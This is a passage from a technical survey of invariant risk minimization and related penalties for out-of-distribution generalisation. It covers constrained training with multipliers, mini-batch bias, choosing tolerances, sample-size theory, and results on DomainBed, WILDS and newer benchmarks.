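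The usual precaution is to train by ERM first and switch the penalty on later, as PAIR does in its descent phase. This should work in the two-bit example. The derivatives in the IRMv1 penalty average to zero at the ERM predictor and along a curve from it to the invariant predictor. The penalty falls steadily along this curve, so sufficiently small steps end at 0.5·X1.

The learning rate may have to be very small. At a penalty weight of 10,000, plain gradient descent leaves that curve if the learning rate is above roughly 0.00007. Huh and Baidya report that their networks often collapsed even when the penalty was introduced late. The steps may have been too large for such a steep objective, but their experiments do not isolate this cause. They also ran a linear regression from several starting points with a penalty weight of 50,000, and most runs did not reach the invariant solution.

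### Mini-batches and squared quantities

Each training step sees only a small batch of examples, and squaring a noisy average inflates it:

expected (batch mean)² = (true mean)² + (variance of a single example's value)/n,

where n is the number of examples. For the invariant predictor in the two-bit example, the derivative in L_IRM has mean zero and variance 0.1875 per example. With 100 examples from each environment, the squared batch means add up to 0.00375 on average. This is about the same as the true penalty of the ERM predictor, 0.0036, although the invariant predictor's true penalty is zero.

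At a weight of 10,000, the error adds 37.5 to the objective. The error shrinks with the square of the output, so a model can reduce it by predicting values closer to zero. The zero predictor has no such error and an average loss of 0.5. Mini-batch noise can therefore make the zero predictor the global minimum of the objective, rather than just a point where training can get stuck.

Splitting each environment's batch into two halves, A and B, removes the error. Multiplying two independent estimates gives the right value on average:

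- for L_IRM, multiply the derivative measured on A by the derivative measured on B, and add the products over environments;
- for L_VREx, subtract the average risk from each environment's risk on A, do the same on B, multiply the two deviations, and average the products over environments.

The correction matters for V-REx too. For the invariant predictor and 100 examples per environment, the ordinary batch estimate of the variance averages 0.0009, so a tolerance of 0.0001 would appear to be violated even though the true variance is zero. However, the split estimates vary more and can be negative.

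A simpler option is to leave the gap unsquared. With two environments, one can bound the gap from above and below, with a separate multiplier for each bound, and a batch gives an unbiased estimate of it. The multiplier term of the augmented Lagrangian can also be estimated without bias. Its squared term is still biased, but at a weight of 10 the error above would add 0.0375 instead of 37.5. Ramirez and colleagues note that noise still makes the multiplier fluctuate instead of settling when its updates rely on batches. A smaller step size or a moving average reduces the fluctuation but delays the response to a real violation.

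### Primal-dual loops for other constraints

The main tests of the primal-dual loop in domain generalisation used constraints other than IRM's and V-REx's. Robey and colleagues used it for the model-based approach described earlier, with a tolerance of 0.025 and one multiplier for all environments. Their convergence theorem assumes that the model almost minimises the Lagrangian between multiplier updates, but their implementation takes only one gradient step between them.

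The Colored MNIST experiments held out each of the three environments in turn. In two cases the network met the bound early and the multiplier decayed to zero. In the third, where the colour reverses, the multiplier rose until the network met the bound. Accuracy averaged 68.5%, against 58.1% with a fixed multiplier and 36.7% for ERM. The advantage over the fixed multiplier came from the environment with reversed colour (63.5% against 27.2%); in one of the others the fixed multiplier did better. The method also beat ERM on PACS, by 85.6% to 83.0%, and on the tissue images of Camelyon17, by 94.8% to 73.3%.

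*Towards Principled Disentanglement for Domain Generalization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the loop without environment labels. One encoder extracts an image's content, another extracts its style, and a decoder must rebuild the image, to within a tolerance, from its own content and another image's style. If the decoder did this exactly, the style would contribute nothing, so the method depends on some slack. The method reached 88.9% accuracy on PACS, against 87.2% for ERM, and 96.6% on Camelyon17, against 95.6%.

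ERM scored 73.3% on Camelyon17 in one paper and 95.6% in the other, so the set-up made a far larger difference than the constraint did in the second paper. Zhang and colleagues selected their models on validation data from the test environment. Their printed algorithm departs from their update rule by replacing a negative violation with zero before updating the multiplier, so the multiplier can rise but never fall. If the code does the same, the method works like a penalty with a rising weight.

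### IRM as a game between environments

Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, avoid both penalties and multipliers. Each environment gets its own classifier, and the model predicts with the average of all of them. The classifiers take turns, and each one changes to lower the average's risk in its own environment:

```
repeat:
    (optional) update the shared representation to lower the total risk
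    for each environment e:
        take a gradient step on classifier e to lower R(average classifier, e)
```

In a Nash equilibrium, no environment can lower its risk by changing only its own classifier. Ahuja and colleagues prove that, for a given representation, these equilibria are exactly the predictors that satisfy the IRM constraint, provided that sums and multiples of allowed classifiers are also allowed. For the proof, suppose some classifier g has lower risk than the current average in environment e. With m environments, changing that environment's classifier to m·g minus the sum of the others makes the average equal to g. So at an equilibrium, no such g exists in any environment.

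An equilibrium does not always exist. If the classifiers in the two-bit example see both bits, no single average of them is best at both β = 0.1 and β = 0.2, so each classifier keeps offsetting the other and their weights grow without limit. Ahuja and colleagues prove that linear classifiers with bounded weights always have an equilibrium, but it is guaranteed to be invariant only if no weight is at its bound. With these bounds, the two-bit game has an equilibrium at w1 = 0.295 and w2 = 0.511, where each classifier has one weight at its bound. This predictor relies mostly on the spurious bit and has a risk of 0.875 at β = 0.9.

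The networks in the experiments oscillated too. On a coloured version of Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, the average classifier swung between 88% training accuracy, when it relied heavily on colour, and 75%, when it hardly used colour. Ahuja and colleagues stop training in the low-accuracy phase, at a threshold they choose by looking at the accuracy curve. The classifier's low reliance on colour therefore depends partly on when training stops, whereas the theory attributes it to the equilibrium.

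With that rule, and all inputs passed to the classifiers unchanged, the game's test accuracy on Colored MNIST was 59.9%, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points over ten runs. IRMv1 reached 62.8%, but with a standard deviation of 9.6 points. This smaller variation between runs is the game's clearest advantage. On the clothing images, the version of the game that also trains a representation reached 70.2%, against 55.3% for IRMv1.

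### Bounds that no model can meet

A user can also set constraints that no model satisfies. In the regression with a cause and an effect, for example, no linear predictor brings both OOD terms to zero. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a multiplier often keeps growing when a constraint cannot be satisfied. If every model violates a bound by at least 0.01, then with η = 20 the multiplier grows by at least 0.2 at each step. After 1,000 steps it is at least 200, and the average loss has little influence on training.

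A multiplier can keep growing even when its bound is feasible, because no finite multiplier can enforce a tolerance of exactly zero on a squared term. This happens even when the invariant predictor is available. In a training log, the violation of an infeasible bound levels off above zero while the multiplier climbs at a steady rate. With a zero bound on a squared term, the violation keeps shrinking and the multiplier climbs more and more slowly. Loosening the tolerance fixes an infeasible bound, and constraining the signed gap instead of its square fixes the zero bound.

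## How tight the bounds should be

A tolerance that is strict for one problem can be too loose to matter for another. In the original two-bit example (α = 0.25), bounding the variance of the risks at 0.0001 cut the loss at β = 0.9 from 0.985 to 0.464. The same bound has no effect with α = 0.1 and training environments at β = 0.2 and 0.25, a setting where IRMv1 fails.

### Penalty values in the two-bit example

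These are the values of the two OOD terms in the second case:

| Predictor | L_IRM | L_VREx | Risk at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.304 |
| Third intersection | 0 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.382 |
| Invariant | 0 | 0 | 0.180 |

All three predictors meet a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ on both terms, so the constrained problem returns ERM, which has the lowest average loss.

The values are small because the training environments are only half as far apart as in the original example, and because the ERM predictor gives the second bit a weight of 0.246 instead of 0.598. L_IRM is smaller still. Its derivative in each environment is ±0.05·w2·(2a·w1 − 1), and 2a·w1 is 1.107 for the ERM predictor, so the bracket is close to zero.

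Tightening the variance bound further does help:

| Bound ε2 | Average training loss | Risk at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ (inactive) | 0.156 | 0.304 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.159 | 0.244 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.171 | 0.198 |
| 0 | 0.180 | 0.180 |

Such small values also explain the very large penalty weights used in practice. For a fixed weight on the variance to make the invariant predictor score better than ERM, it has to exceed about 800 here, against 60 in the original example. For L_IRM the figures are about 7,000 and 44. (Even then IRMv1 prefers the third intersection.)

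Both terms also depend on the units of the loss. Doubling the loss doubles the average but quadruples both terms, so a tolerance is easier to judge by its square root. A variance of 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ means that each training risk is 0.0055 from the average, or 3.5% of ERM's average loss.

### Telling a small variance from noise

An experiment can only estimate these values, because it averages each risk over a finite sample. For the ERM predictor with α = 0.1, the loss on a single example has a standard deviation of about 0.38, while the two training risks differ by only 0.011. The table shows how many examples each environment needs before the ERM predictor's departure from invariance reaches two standard errors.

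| Quantity | α = 0.25, β = 0.1 and 0.2 | α = 0.1, β = 0.2 and 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two risks | 125 | 9,600 |
| Derivative in L_IRM, in both environments | 400 | 300,000 |

If the difference in risks is two standard errors, a test at the 5% level would miss it about half the time. Detecting it with 80% probability when α = 0.1 takes about 19,000 examples per environment.

As with mini-batches, even an invariant predictor shows some variance. If its risks are equal in all m environments, its loss has variance σ² per example and each environment has n examples, the measured variance of the risks averages

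(1 − 1/m)·σ²/n.

For the invariant predictor with α = 0.1, σ² is 0.23, so two environments of 1,000 examples each give a noise floor of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, almost four times ERM's true variance.

Dividing the same data into more environments raises the floor. With 60,000 examples, the floor is 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ for two environments and 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ for sixty. The average loss pools all the examples, but the variance depends on how precisely each environment's risk is estimated. Subtracting the expected noise removes the bias but not the fluctuation, which is still about 4 × 10⁻⁵ with sixty environments.

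### Invariance lost in finite samples

Kamath and colleagues show that sampling error can make an exact constraint rule out the predictor it is meant to find. They take three environments with α = 0.25 and β = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, from which IRM recovers the invariant predictor. They then shift the rates slightly to imitate finite samples, changing α to 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251, and β to 0.105, 0.195 and 0.302. An error of 0.005 in α is typical of a sample of about 7,500. With these rates, only the zero predictor has L_IRM = 0.

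The change has little effect on IRMv1 with a moderate weight. As the weight rises, the solution stays close to the one for the exact rates and then jumps to the zero predictor. Kamath and colleagues suggest that the weight could grow with the sample size, but they know of no principled way to choose it.

A small tolerance solves the problem in this example. On the shifted rates, the invariant predictor 0.5·X1 has an L_IRM of 5.1 × 10⁻⁵, while ERM's is about 0.008. Any tolerance between those values, which differ by a factor of about 160, admits the invariant predictor and excludes ERM.

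Very large penalty weights make the objective mostly measure noise. Kamath and colleagues trained 100 networks with random settings on the original Colored MNIST. The network with the lowest IRMv1 objective at a weight of one million had a clearly higher test loss than the zero predictor. With 30,000 examples in each of two environments, sampling noise alone gives the invariant two-bit predictor an L_IRM of about 1.25 × 10⁻⁵. At a weight of one million, this noise adds about 12.5 to the objective, while the two risks together add only 0.75.

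### What sample-complexity theory offers

Ahuja and colleagues analyse IRM in the constrained form, with a tolerance ε on the average squared derivative. Suppose the learner chooses from H candidate predictors and accepts a failure probability of δ. For their linear models, with sufficiently varied environments, a total of

16·G⁴/ε² × ln(2H/δ)

examples ensures that the squared distance between the learned coefficients and the ideal ones is at most ε. Here G is the largest possible size of the derivative on one example. For ERM, coming within ν of the lowest average loss takes 8·B²/ν² × ln(2H/δ) examples, where B is the largest possible loss.

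The two formulas look alike, but ε limits a squared quantity. With G = B = 1, 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, an accuracy of 0.01 takes about 850,000 examples for the average loss and about 17 billion for the derivative, where it corresponds to ε = 0.0001.

In practice, much less data is enough, because the bound assumes the worst distribution and covers all candidates at once. For the invariant predictor in the original two-bit example, the expected noise in L_IRM falls to 0.0001 with 3,750 examples per environment. The formula is more useful for showing that halving the tolerance can greatly increase the data needed to enforce it.

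The same paper shows more generally that recovering exactly the set of candidates that meet the bound ε requires a sample that grows with 1/κ², where κ is the distance between ε and the nearest candidate's penalty. Setting ε in the middle of a wide gap between the penalties of good and bad predictors therefore requires far less data than setting it very close to a candidate's penalty.

Ahuja and colleagues also varied the size of the training set from 1,000 to 60,000 images on their four versions of Colored MNIST. In the three versions where the probability of a label given the image changes between environments, ERM did poorly at every size. IRM did better, but its error was still 0.45 when a hidden common cause linked colour and label, compared with 0.7 for ERM and 0.5 for guessing. Ahuja and colleagues suspect that this version needs more samples.

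Two papers from September 2026 look for general rules on sample size, but their proofs do not hold. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, considers ERM trained on E environments and derives a minimum number of examples for each one, of the form

A/(E·η²) + C/η,

where η is the permitted error and A and C are constants. The requirement falls as environments are added, but never below C/η. The proof assumes that one classifier trained on all environments fits them at least as well as separate classifiers fitted to each. The opposite is true. If two environments have exactly opposite labels, one classifier is wrong on half of the pooled examples however many there are, while the theorem implies that its excess error vanishes.

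The other paper, *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026), studies ERM with a penalty on the size of the model. Its bound on the gap between test and training loss tightens as the penalty weight grows, apart from a term for the distance between training and test environments. Used alone, the bound would favour an unlimited weight, and Zheng acknowledges being unable to say how to choose one. The paper's basic inequality also fails for two environments with one example each, where the loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average loss exceeds its expected value by 0.5 a quarter of the time, but the inequality allows this at most 1.8% of the time.

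### Penalties that remove a feature and penalties that shrink it

The required strength of a penalty also depends on its shape near zero. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* analyses this with Landau theory, which physicists use to describe how a magnet loses its magnetisation at a critical temperature. The penalty's strength corresponds to the temperature, and the model's use of a feature corresponds to the magnetisation.

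The basic model has one feature, whose coefficient is the product of two trained weights, w and θ. Training minimises

−a·wθ + ½(q + λ4·γ)·(wθ)² + ½(μ + λ2·γ)·w² + ½μ·θ².

Here a is the average product of the feature and the label, and q is the curvature of the loss. The weight decay μ penalises large weights, and γ measures how much the feature varies between environments. λ2 and λ4 are the strengths of two penalties, one on w² and one on (wθ)².

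Close to zero, only the terms of second order in the weights matter. They pull both weights back to zero if μ(μ + λ2·γ) exceeds a², which gives a threshold for λ2:

λ2 = (a²/μ − μ)/γ.

Above this strength the model does not use the feature at all. Below it, the size of the coefficient is

(|a| − √(μ(μ + λ2·γ))) / (q + λ4·γ).

The other strength, λ4, appears only in the denominator, so it can make the coefficient as small as one likes but never zero. With the paper's values a = 0.5, q = 2.25, γ = 1 and μ = 0.2, the threshold is (1.25 − 0.2)/1 = 1.05. Applying each penalty on its own gives these coefficients:

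| Strength | Penalty on w² | Penalty on (wθ)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.109 |
| 1.05 | 0 | 0.091 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.003 |

The threshold depends on weight decay. Without weight decay, the model could keep the same coefficient with almost no penalty by shrinking w and enlarging θ, so no finite penalty strength would remove the feature.

### A range that keeps the stable feature

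With a stable and a spurious feature, each has its own threshold. A strength λ2 removes the spurious feature and keeps the stable one if

(a²/μ − μ)/γ for the spurious feature < λ2 < (a²/μ − μ)/γ for the stable feature.

The spurious feature may be the better predictor in training, provided that it varies enough between environments.

The paper's experiments include a case where a = 0.8 for the spurious feature, a = 0.6 for the stable one and μ = 0.2. One of the penalties, MMD-mean, acts on differences between the environments' average feature values. The stable feature's true average is the same everywhere, so its γ should be zero, but sampling error makes it positive. Putting the measured values of γ into the formula gives these approximate thresholds:

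| Examples per environment | γ, spurious | γ, stable | Threshold, spurious | Threshold, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 5.09 | 0.0286 | 0.59 | 56 |
| 8,192 | 5.34 | 0.00053 | 0.56 | 3,000 |

More data barely changes the lower end of the range but raises the upper end about fiftyfold. The upper end shifted in the same direction in the trained models, which lost the stable feature at lower strengths when they had only 256 examples per environment.

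### Where IRMv1 and V-REx fall

The paper puts IRMv1 in the same class as the penalty on (wθ)², and V-REx too, but only when the zero predictor has the same risk in every environment. When that condition holds, neither method moves the threshold, so some use of the spurious feature remains at any finite penalty strength.

V-REx should shrink a feature gradually, with small deviations at high strengths. A model that sees only the second bit, with β = 0.2 and 0.25 and no weight decay, shows how slowly. Its best coefficient under a weight of c on the variance is

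0.55/(1 + 0.005·c).

Reducing the coefficient to 1% of its original value takes a weight of 19,800. Penalising the standard deviation instead removes the bit entirely at a weight of 11, because the standard deviation is proportional to the coefficient and not to its square.

For IRMv1, the paper predicts that reliance on a feature may rise and fall as the penalty gets stronger, then drop sharply at large strengths, because the sixth-order term is negative and the eighth-order term is positive. The same one-bit model shows such a drop. As the weight on L_IRM rises from zero, the best coefficient falls only from 0.55 to 0.545, then drops to about 0.005 at a weight of about 100. Someone who tried only weights up to 50 would wrongly conclude that the penalty had no effect.

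These classifications largely held for ReLU networks, but the changes occurred at different strengths. The formulas can therefore indicate what kind of path to expect in a network, but they cannot be used to choose the weight.

An experiment with MNIST digits shows how much the data matter. A bright mark in the corner of the image was positively correlated with the label in training and negatively correlated with it in the test environments. In one version, all four training environments contained the same 43,370 digit images with the same label errors, and only the marks differed. In the other, each environment had its own 10,840 images, with digit and label counts matched across environments. The table compares ERM with V-REx at one strength for each version. Test ranking is the probability that the network scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives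 0.5.

| Setting | V-REx weight | Response to the mark (ERM = 1) | Test ranking, ERM | Test ranking, V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same images | 30,000 | 0.006 | 0.215 | 0.735 |
| Different images | 1,000 | 0.088 | 0.217 | 0.545 |

When every environment had the same images, V-REx almost eliminated the response to the mark and still recognised the digits well. When the images differed between environments, suppressing the response to the mark overlapped much more with losing the ability to recognise the digits. The second version also had fewer images per environment, so the experiment does not show how much of the change came from the smaller samples and how much from the differences between images. Data from real hospitals or countries resemble the second version.

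### Choosing ε

The noise floor sets the lower limit on the tolerance. With two environments and equal true risks, the measured variance stays below 3.84 times the floor in about 95% of samples, so a tolerance at that level will seldom reject an invariant predictor by chance. The variance should be measured on held-out examples from the training environments, because a network that has memorised its training set has almost no variance in risk across environments on that set.

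For the invariant predictor with α = 0.1, this rule gives a tolerance of 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ with 5,000 examples per environment. ERM's true variance is 3.0 × 10⁻⁵, already below that tolerance, so the bound would be inactive. With 30,000 examples per environment, the tolerance is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, and the risk at β = 0.9 falls from 0.304 to 0.262. The invariant predictor's risk is 0.180, so even with 60,000 examples in total, the bound set by this rule achieves only about a third of the possible improvement.

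A user who knows how far conditions may shift can calculate the variance bound from an acceptable loss. In this example, the risk at β = 0.9 is the average training loss plus 27 times the standard deviation of the training risks. Keeping the excess over the average below 0.05 requires a variance of at most 3.4 × 10⁻⁶. By the rule above, a bound this tight would require about 130,000 examples per environment.

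Reference models help to place the tolerance between these limits. ERM's value is the upper limit, and setting ε2 to a tenth of it reduces the permitted difference between two risks to about a third of ERM's. Training a model known to ignore the spurious feature, such as a network trained on grey images, shows what value is attainable on the same data.

Using ERM as the reference fails when label noise differs between environments. In the regression with a cause and an effect, the variance of ERM's errors is below 0.25, so a tolerance based on that variance would exclude the causal predictor, which needs a bound of 25. A reference model that uses only trusted inputs would reveal the problem.

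Risk Variance Penalization avoids a search by setting its weight to 1.96/√m, where m is the number of environments. With α = 0.1 and two environments, the weight is 1.39, which has the same effect as a variance bound of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ and gives a risk of 0.272 at β = 0.9. Removing the second bit would take a weight of 11. The rule also lowers the weight as environments are added, because more environments give a better estimate of the population's average risk. It is therefore a reasonable starting point for someone who expects new environments to resemble the training ones, but it is too loose for a reversal like the one at β = 0.9.

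## Results on realistic benchmarks

A user who cannot derive a tolerance from an acceptable loss has to train several models and pick one. Researchers who compare methods on a benchmark also pick a model for each method, and how they pick can change IRM's score by tens of percentage points. The two best-known benchmarks for OOD generalisation are DomainBed (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) and WILDS (Koh et al., 2021).

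### DomainBed

DomainBed is a set of image-classification datasets with common rules for training and testing. The datasets include Colored MNIST, PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita. The environments in PACS are four visual styles, as are those in OfficeHome, which contains images of everyday objects. In VLCS, the environments are four photograph collections, and in Terra Incognita they are four places where cameras photographed wild animals.

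The experimenter holds out one environment, trains on the others and measures accuracy on the one held out. The score is the average accuracy after each environment has been held out once. For every method, the experimenter runs a random search over its settings and picks one by accuracy on validation images, which can come from the training environments or from the test environment. A real user would have no labelled data from the test environment.

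Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no method reliably outperformed ERM. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* added V-REx to the comparison on the four cheapest datasets, selecting models on the training environments. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Method | Colored MNIST | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 67.5 |
| IRM | 51.8 | 78.1 | 84.4 | 66.6 |
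| V-REx | 52.1 | 77.9 | 85.8 | 66.7 |

The three methods' average scores over the four datasets are within half a point of one another. The largest gap on any one dataset is 1.4 points, between V-REx and IRM on PACS, which is only slightly more than the uncertainty of IRM's score.

The 52% for Colored MNIST averages three very different results. When Chen and colleagues ran DomainBed, ERM scored 71.0% with the environment β = 0.1 held out, 73.4% with β = 0.2 held out and 10.0% with β = 0.9 held out. In the first two cases, the training data include the reversed environment, β = 0.9, so colour agrees with the label only 45% or 50% of the time and ERM learns the digit without an invariance penalty. Only the third case tests whether a method can avoid relying on a feature that helped in training, and IRMv1 scored 9.9% there. But the same penalty reached 67.3% in the experiment described earlier,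 where Chen and colleagues tuned it on validation data that resembled the test environment.

### Choosing a model by validation accuracy

Those two experiments also differed in other settings, but the selection rule alone could produce such a gap. Tightening a bound removes models from the feasible set, so it cannot lower the best achievable average loss. Apart from sampling error, someone who picks the tolerance with the lowest average loss on fresh data from the training environments will therefore pick the loosest one, which gives ERM.

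On Colored MNIST, selecting models by validation accuracy also undoes what the constraint achieved. In the training environments, a model that predicts from the colour is right 85% of the time, and one that predicts from the digit is right at most 75% of the time. Selection therefore favours the colour model, whether the search is over tolerances, penalty weights or stopping times.

Chen and colleagues propose a selection rule that also weighs the OOD terms. As in PAIR's training method, each loss has a preference, and the rule favours the trained model that comes closest to making the products of loss and preference equal. They suggest estimating upper limits for the losses from the training history and then setting the preference for the OOD terms slightly higher. For IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, the rule changed the test accuracies as follows:

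| Environment held out | Selected by validation accuracy | Selected with the OOD terms as well |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 72.3 | 67.4 |
| β = 0.2 | 72.6 | 64.8 |
| β = 0.9 | 9.9 | 24.2 |

Accuracy rises by 14.3 points in the reversed environment and falls by 4.9 and 7.8 points in the other two, so the average only increases from 51.6% to 52.1%. The reversed environment's accuracy of 24.2% is still far worse than guessing, so the selected network must rely heavily on colour. Accuracy may fall in the other two environments because small OOD terms can also indicate a model that has learned little, such as the zero predictor, whose OOD terms are all zero.

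The rule gave a better trade-off for Fishr, a method that matches the variance of gradients across environments. Fishr's accuracy rose from 9.9% to 22.6% in the reversed environment and fell by 3.1 and 2.2 points in the other two. Group DRO gained 3.1 points in the reversed environment and lost no accuracy in the others.

On Terra Incognita, the rule raised IRMv1's accuracy at its worst camera location from 35.6% to 37.0% but lowered its average over the four locations from 44.9% to 41.1%. ERM was more accurate on both measures, with 39.7% at its worst location and 46.4% on average. On PACS, the rule raised IRMv1's accuracy in all four styles, by 0.8 to 3.0 points. However, the validation accuracy in that comparison was measured on the test environment.

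The constrained problem suggests a simpler selection rule. The user sets a tolerance for each OOD term, discards every trained model that exceeds any of these tolerances on held-out data, and keeps the remaining model with the lowest average loss. In the original two-bit example, a variance tolerance of 0.001 would reject the ERM predictor, whose variance is 0.0026. The user still has to choose the tolerances, and sampling noise limits how tight they can be.

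### WILDS

WILDS collects data from applications in which the environments arise naturally. It covers images, text and satellite data, and each dataset has its own score:

| Dataset | Task | Environments or groups | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Find tumours in tissue images | Hospitals | Average accuracy |
| CivilComments | Find toxic online comments | Demographic identities mentioned | Worst-group accuracy |
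| FMoW | Classify land use from satellite images | Years and world regions | Worst-region accuracy |
| iWildCam | Identify animals in wildlife photographs | Cameras | Macro F1 |
| PovertyMap | Estimate wealth from satellite images | Countries, urban and rural areas | Worst-group correlation |
| RxRx1 | Identify the genetic treatment of cells | Laboratory batches | Average accuracy |

Macro F1 combines missed animals and false alarms into a score for each species and averages the scores, so rare species count as much as common ones. In CivilComments, unlike the other benchmarks, the groups in the test data also occur in training. It therefore tests performance on known groups, which is what group DRO is designed for.

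Chen and colleagues published these results in 2022. All figures are percentages except those for PovertyMap.

| Method | Camelyon17 | CivilComments | FMoW | iWildCam | PovertyMap | RxRx1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.3 | 56.0 | 32.3 | 30.8 | 0.45 | 29.9 |
| Group DRO | 68.4 | 70.0 | 30.8 | 23.8 | 0.39 | 23.0 |
| IRMv1 | 64.2 | 66.3 | 30.0 | 15.1 | 0.43 | 8.2 |
| V-REx | 71.5 | 64.9 | 27.2 | 27.6 | 0.40 | 7.5 |
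| Both penalties, fixed weight | 67.0 | 74.3 | 33.7 | 26.6 | 0.45 | 28.7 |
| PAIR | 74.0 | 75.2 | 35.5 | 27.9 | 0.47 | 28.8 |

IRMv1 scores below ERM on every dataset except CivilComments. V-REx scores below ERM on four of the six datasets, and its lead on Camelyon17 is weak evidence of an improvement because scores there vary by six to eight points between runs. PAIR has the best average rank of the nine methods compared. Its advantage over ERM is large on CivilComments, moderate on FMoW and within the noise on Camelyon17 and PovertyMap. ERM does better than PAIR on iWildCam and RxRx1.

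The failure on RxRx1 probably reflects the training settings more than the constraints. V-REx with a weight of zero is ERM, so a search that included small enough weights should have found a model that scores close to ERM's 29.9%. Each penalty alone scores about 8%, but their sum scores 28.7%. If the penalties were the main cause of the low scores, combining them would be unlikely to help.

A further experiment on CivilComments raises doubts about whether the penalties caused the gain. Chen and colleagues tried nine combinations of fixed weights for the two penalties, and all scored between 70.1% and 74.3%. Even a weight of 0.01 on each gave 72.5%, 16.5 points above ERM. If the training risks lie between 0 and 1, their variance is at most 0.25, so the V-REx penalty with a weight of 0.01 adds at most 0.0025 to the objective. A term that small is unlikely to have caused most of the improvement.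 Another difference in training, such as how often each group appears in a batch, may have contributed more.

On FMoW, by contrast, the penalty weights clearly mattered. The best combination scored 34.4%, while a weight of 100 on both penalties scored 13.1%. PAIR's 35.5% is about one standard deviation above the best fixed weights. Its main practical benefit on this dataset is avoiding weights that perform badly.

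### A comparison from 2026

The DomainBed and WILDS figures above date from 2020 to 2022 and are now mainly of historical interest. Newer comparisons still give mixed results. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez, 2026) compares IRM with ERM on networks pretrained on ImageNet. Its datasets include Spawrious, a set of synthetic dog images whose backgrounds change between training and test. In the easy version one background replaces another, and in the hard version several backgrounds change at once.

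| Dataset | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | IRM, average | IRM, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 33.0 | 25.1 | 65.1 | 64.6 |
| Waterbirds | 62.9 | 23.7 | 89.2 | 84.4 |
| Spawrious, easy | 91.0 | 84.1 | 93.0 | 86.2 |
| Spawrious, hard | 77.4 | 54.9 | 64.7 | 35.2 |

IRM is far ahead of ERM on the first two datasets, slightly ahead on the third and far behind on the fourth. ERM drew its training examples at random while IRM drew them evenly from the environments, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of IRM's penalty. On Waterbirds, five other methods that used some form of balanced sampling also reached between 84.7% and 86.0% accuracy in the worst group. Their penalties have little in common, so the sampling may explain much of the 60-point gap to ERM.

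Sampling evenly from the environments cannot explain IRM's result on the hard version of Spawrious. IRM scored 35.2% in the worst group, while three other methods that also sampled evenly scored between 53.7% and 55.4%, about the same as ERM.

Medina and colleagues' method reached 66.3%. It trains one network to recognise the dog and another to recognise the background, computes a heat map of the image regions each network relies on, and penalises overlap between the two maps. This requires a background label for every training image, whereas IRM requires only a label for the environment each image came from. The new method therefore has more information about what to ignore.

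### Extrapolating the IRM penalty

In 2025, Yoshida and Slavakis tried to improve IRMv1 for training environments that are too similar. As described earlier, they square the derivative for each example before averaging. J denotes this average in one environment. The worst-case version of their penalty replaces the risk in the MM-REx formula with J, and k sets how far to extrapolate. The variance version adds γ times the variance of J across environments to the sum of J. In the two-bit example with squared loss, the sum alone is lower for the ERM predictor than for the invariant one. The worst-case version with k = 1 reverses this order, with 0.261 for ERM and 0.188 for the invariant predictor. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, even the sum alone is lower for the invariant predictor, at 0.453 compared with 0.628 for ERM.

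The new penalties are zero for the zero predictor but not for the invariant predictor, so a very large weight pulls the outputs towards zero. Accuracy would not show this, because it depends only on the sign of the output. Yoshida and Slavakis used a weight of one million for the coloured datasets.

They first tested the method on a simulated regression with five causes and five effects of the label. The environments differ in one number, the standard deviation of both the causes and the noise in the effects. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated coefficients on the causes, averaged over three runs:

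| Standard deviation in the two environments | IRMv1 | Variance version | Worst-case version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.42 | 1.15 | 1.01 |

Extrapolation lowers the error in every row, although the errors in the first row vary widely between runs. The true coefficients are all 1, so a model that ignored the causes would have an error of 1. In the last row, none of the three methods does better than that.

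On images, the test accuracies with a ResNet-18 network were these:

| Method | Colored MNIST | Coloured Fashion MNIST | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9 | 28.4 | 76.7 | 57.7 |
| IRMv1 | 64.7 | 74.3 | 75.5 | 58.4 |
| Variance version | 68.1 | 74.8 | 75.9 | 58.4 |
| Worst-case version | 66.8 | 73.5 | 72.7 | 59.0 |

The large gains over ERM are all on the two coloured datasets, where Yoshida and Slavakis selected models using data from the test environment. For PACS and VLCS, they used data from the training environments. Averaged over PACS and VLCS, ERM and the variance version both score 67.2%, and IRMv1 scores 67.0%. Extrapolation thus improves IRMv1 on tasks where IRMv1 already beats ERM, but gives no clear advantage on the collections of real pictures.

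Network size affected which version worked better. On Colored MNIST, a small network with about 0.3 million parameters reached 67.0% with the worst-case version and 65.9% with the variance version. The variance version did better with ResNet-18, which has about 11.7 million parameters. Yoshida and Slavakis also added the variance version to two other IRM methods, which raised those methods' averages over the four datasets by 0.7 and 1.5 points.

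### Language and multimodal models

Some work on large language models adds an IRM-type term to the training objective, while other work only uses the idea of IRM to explain a result.

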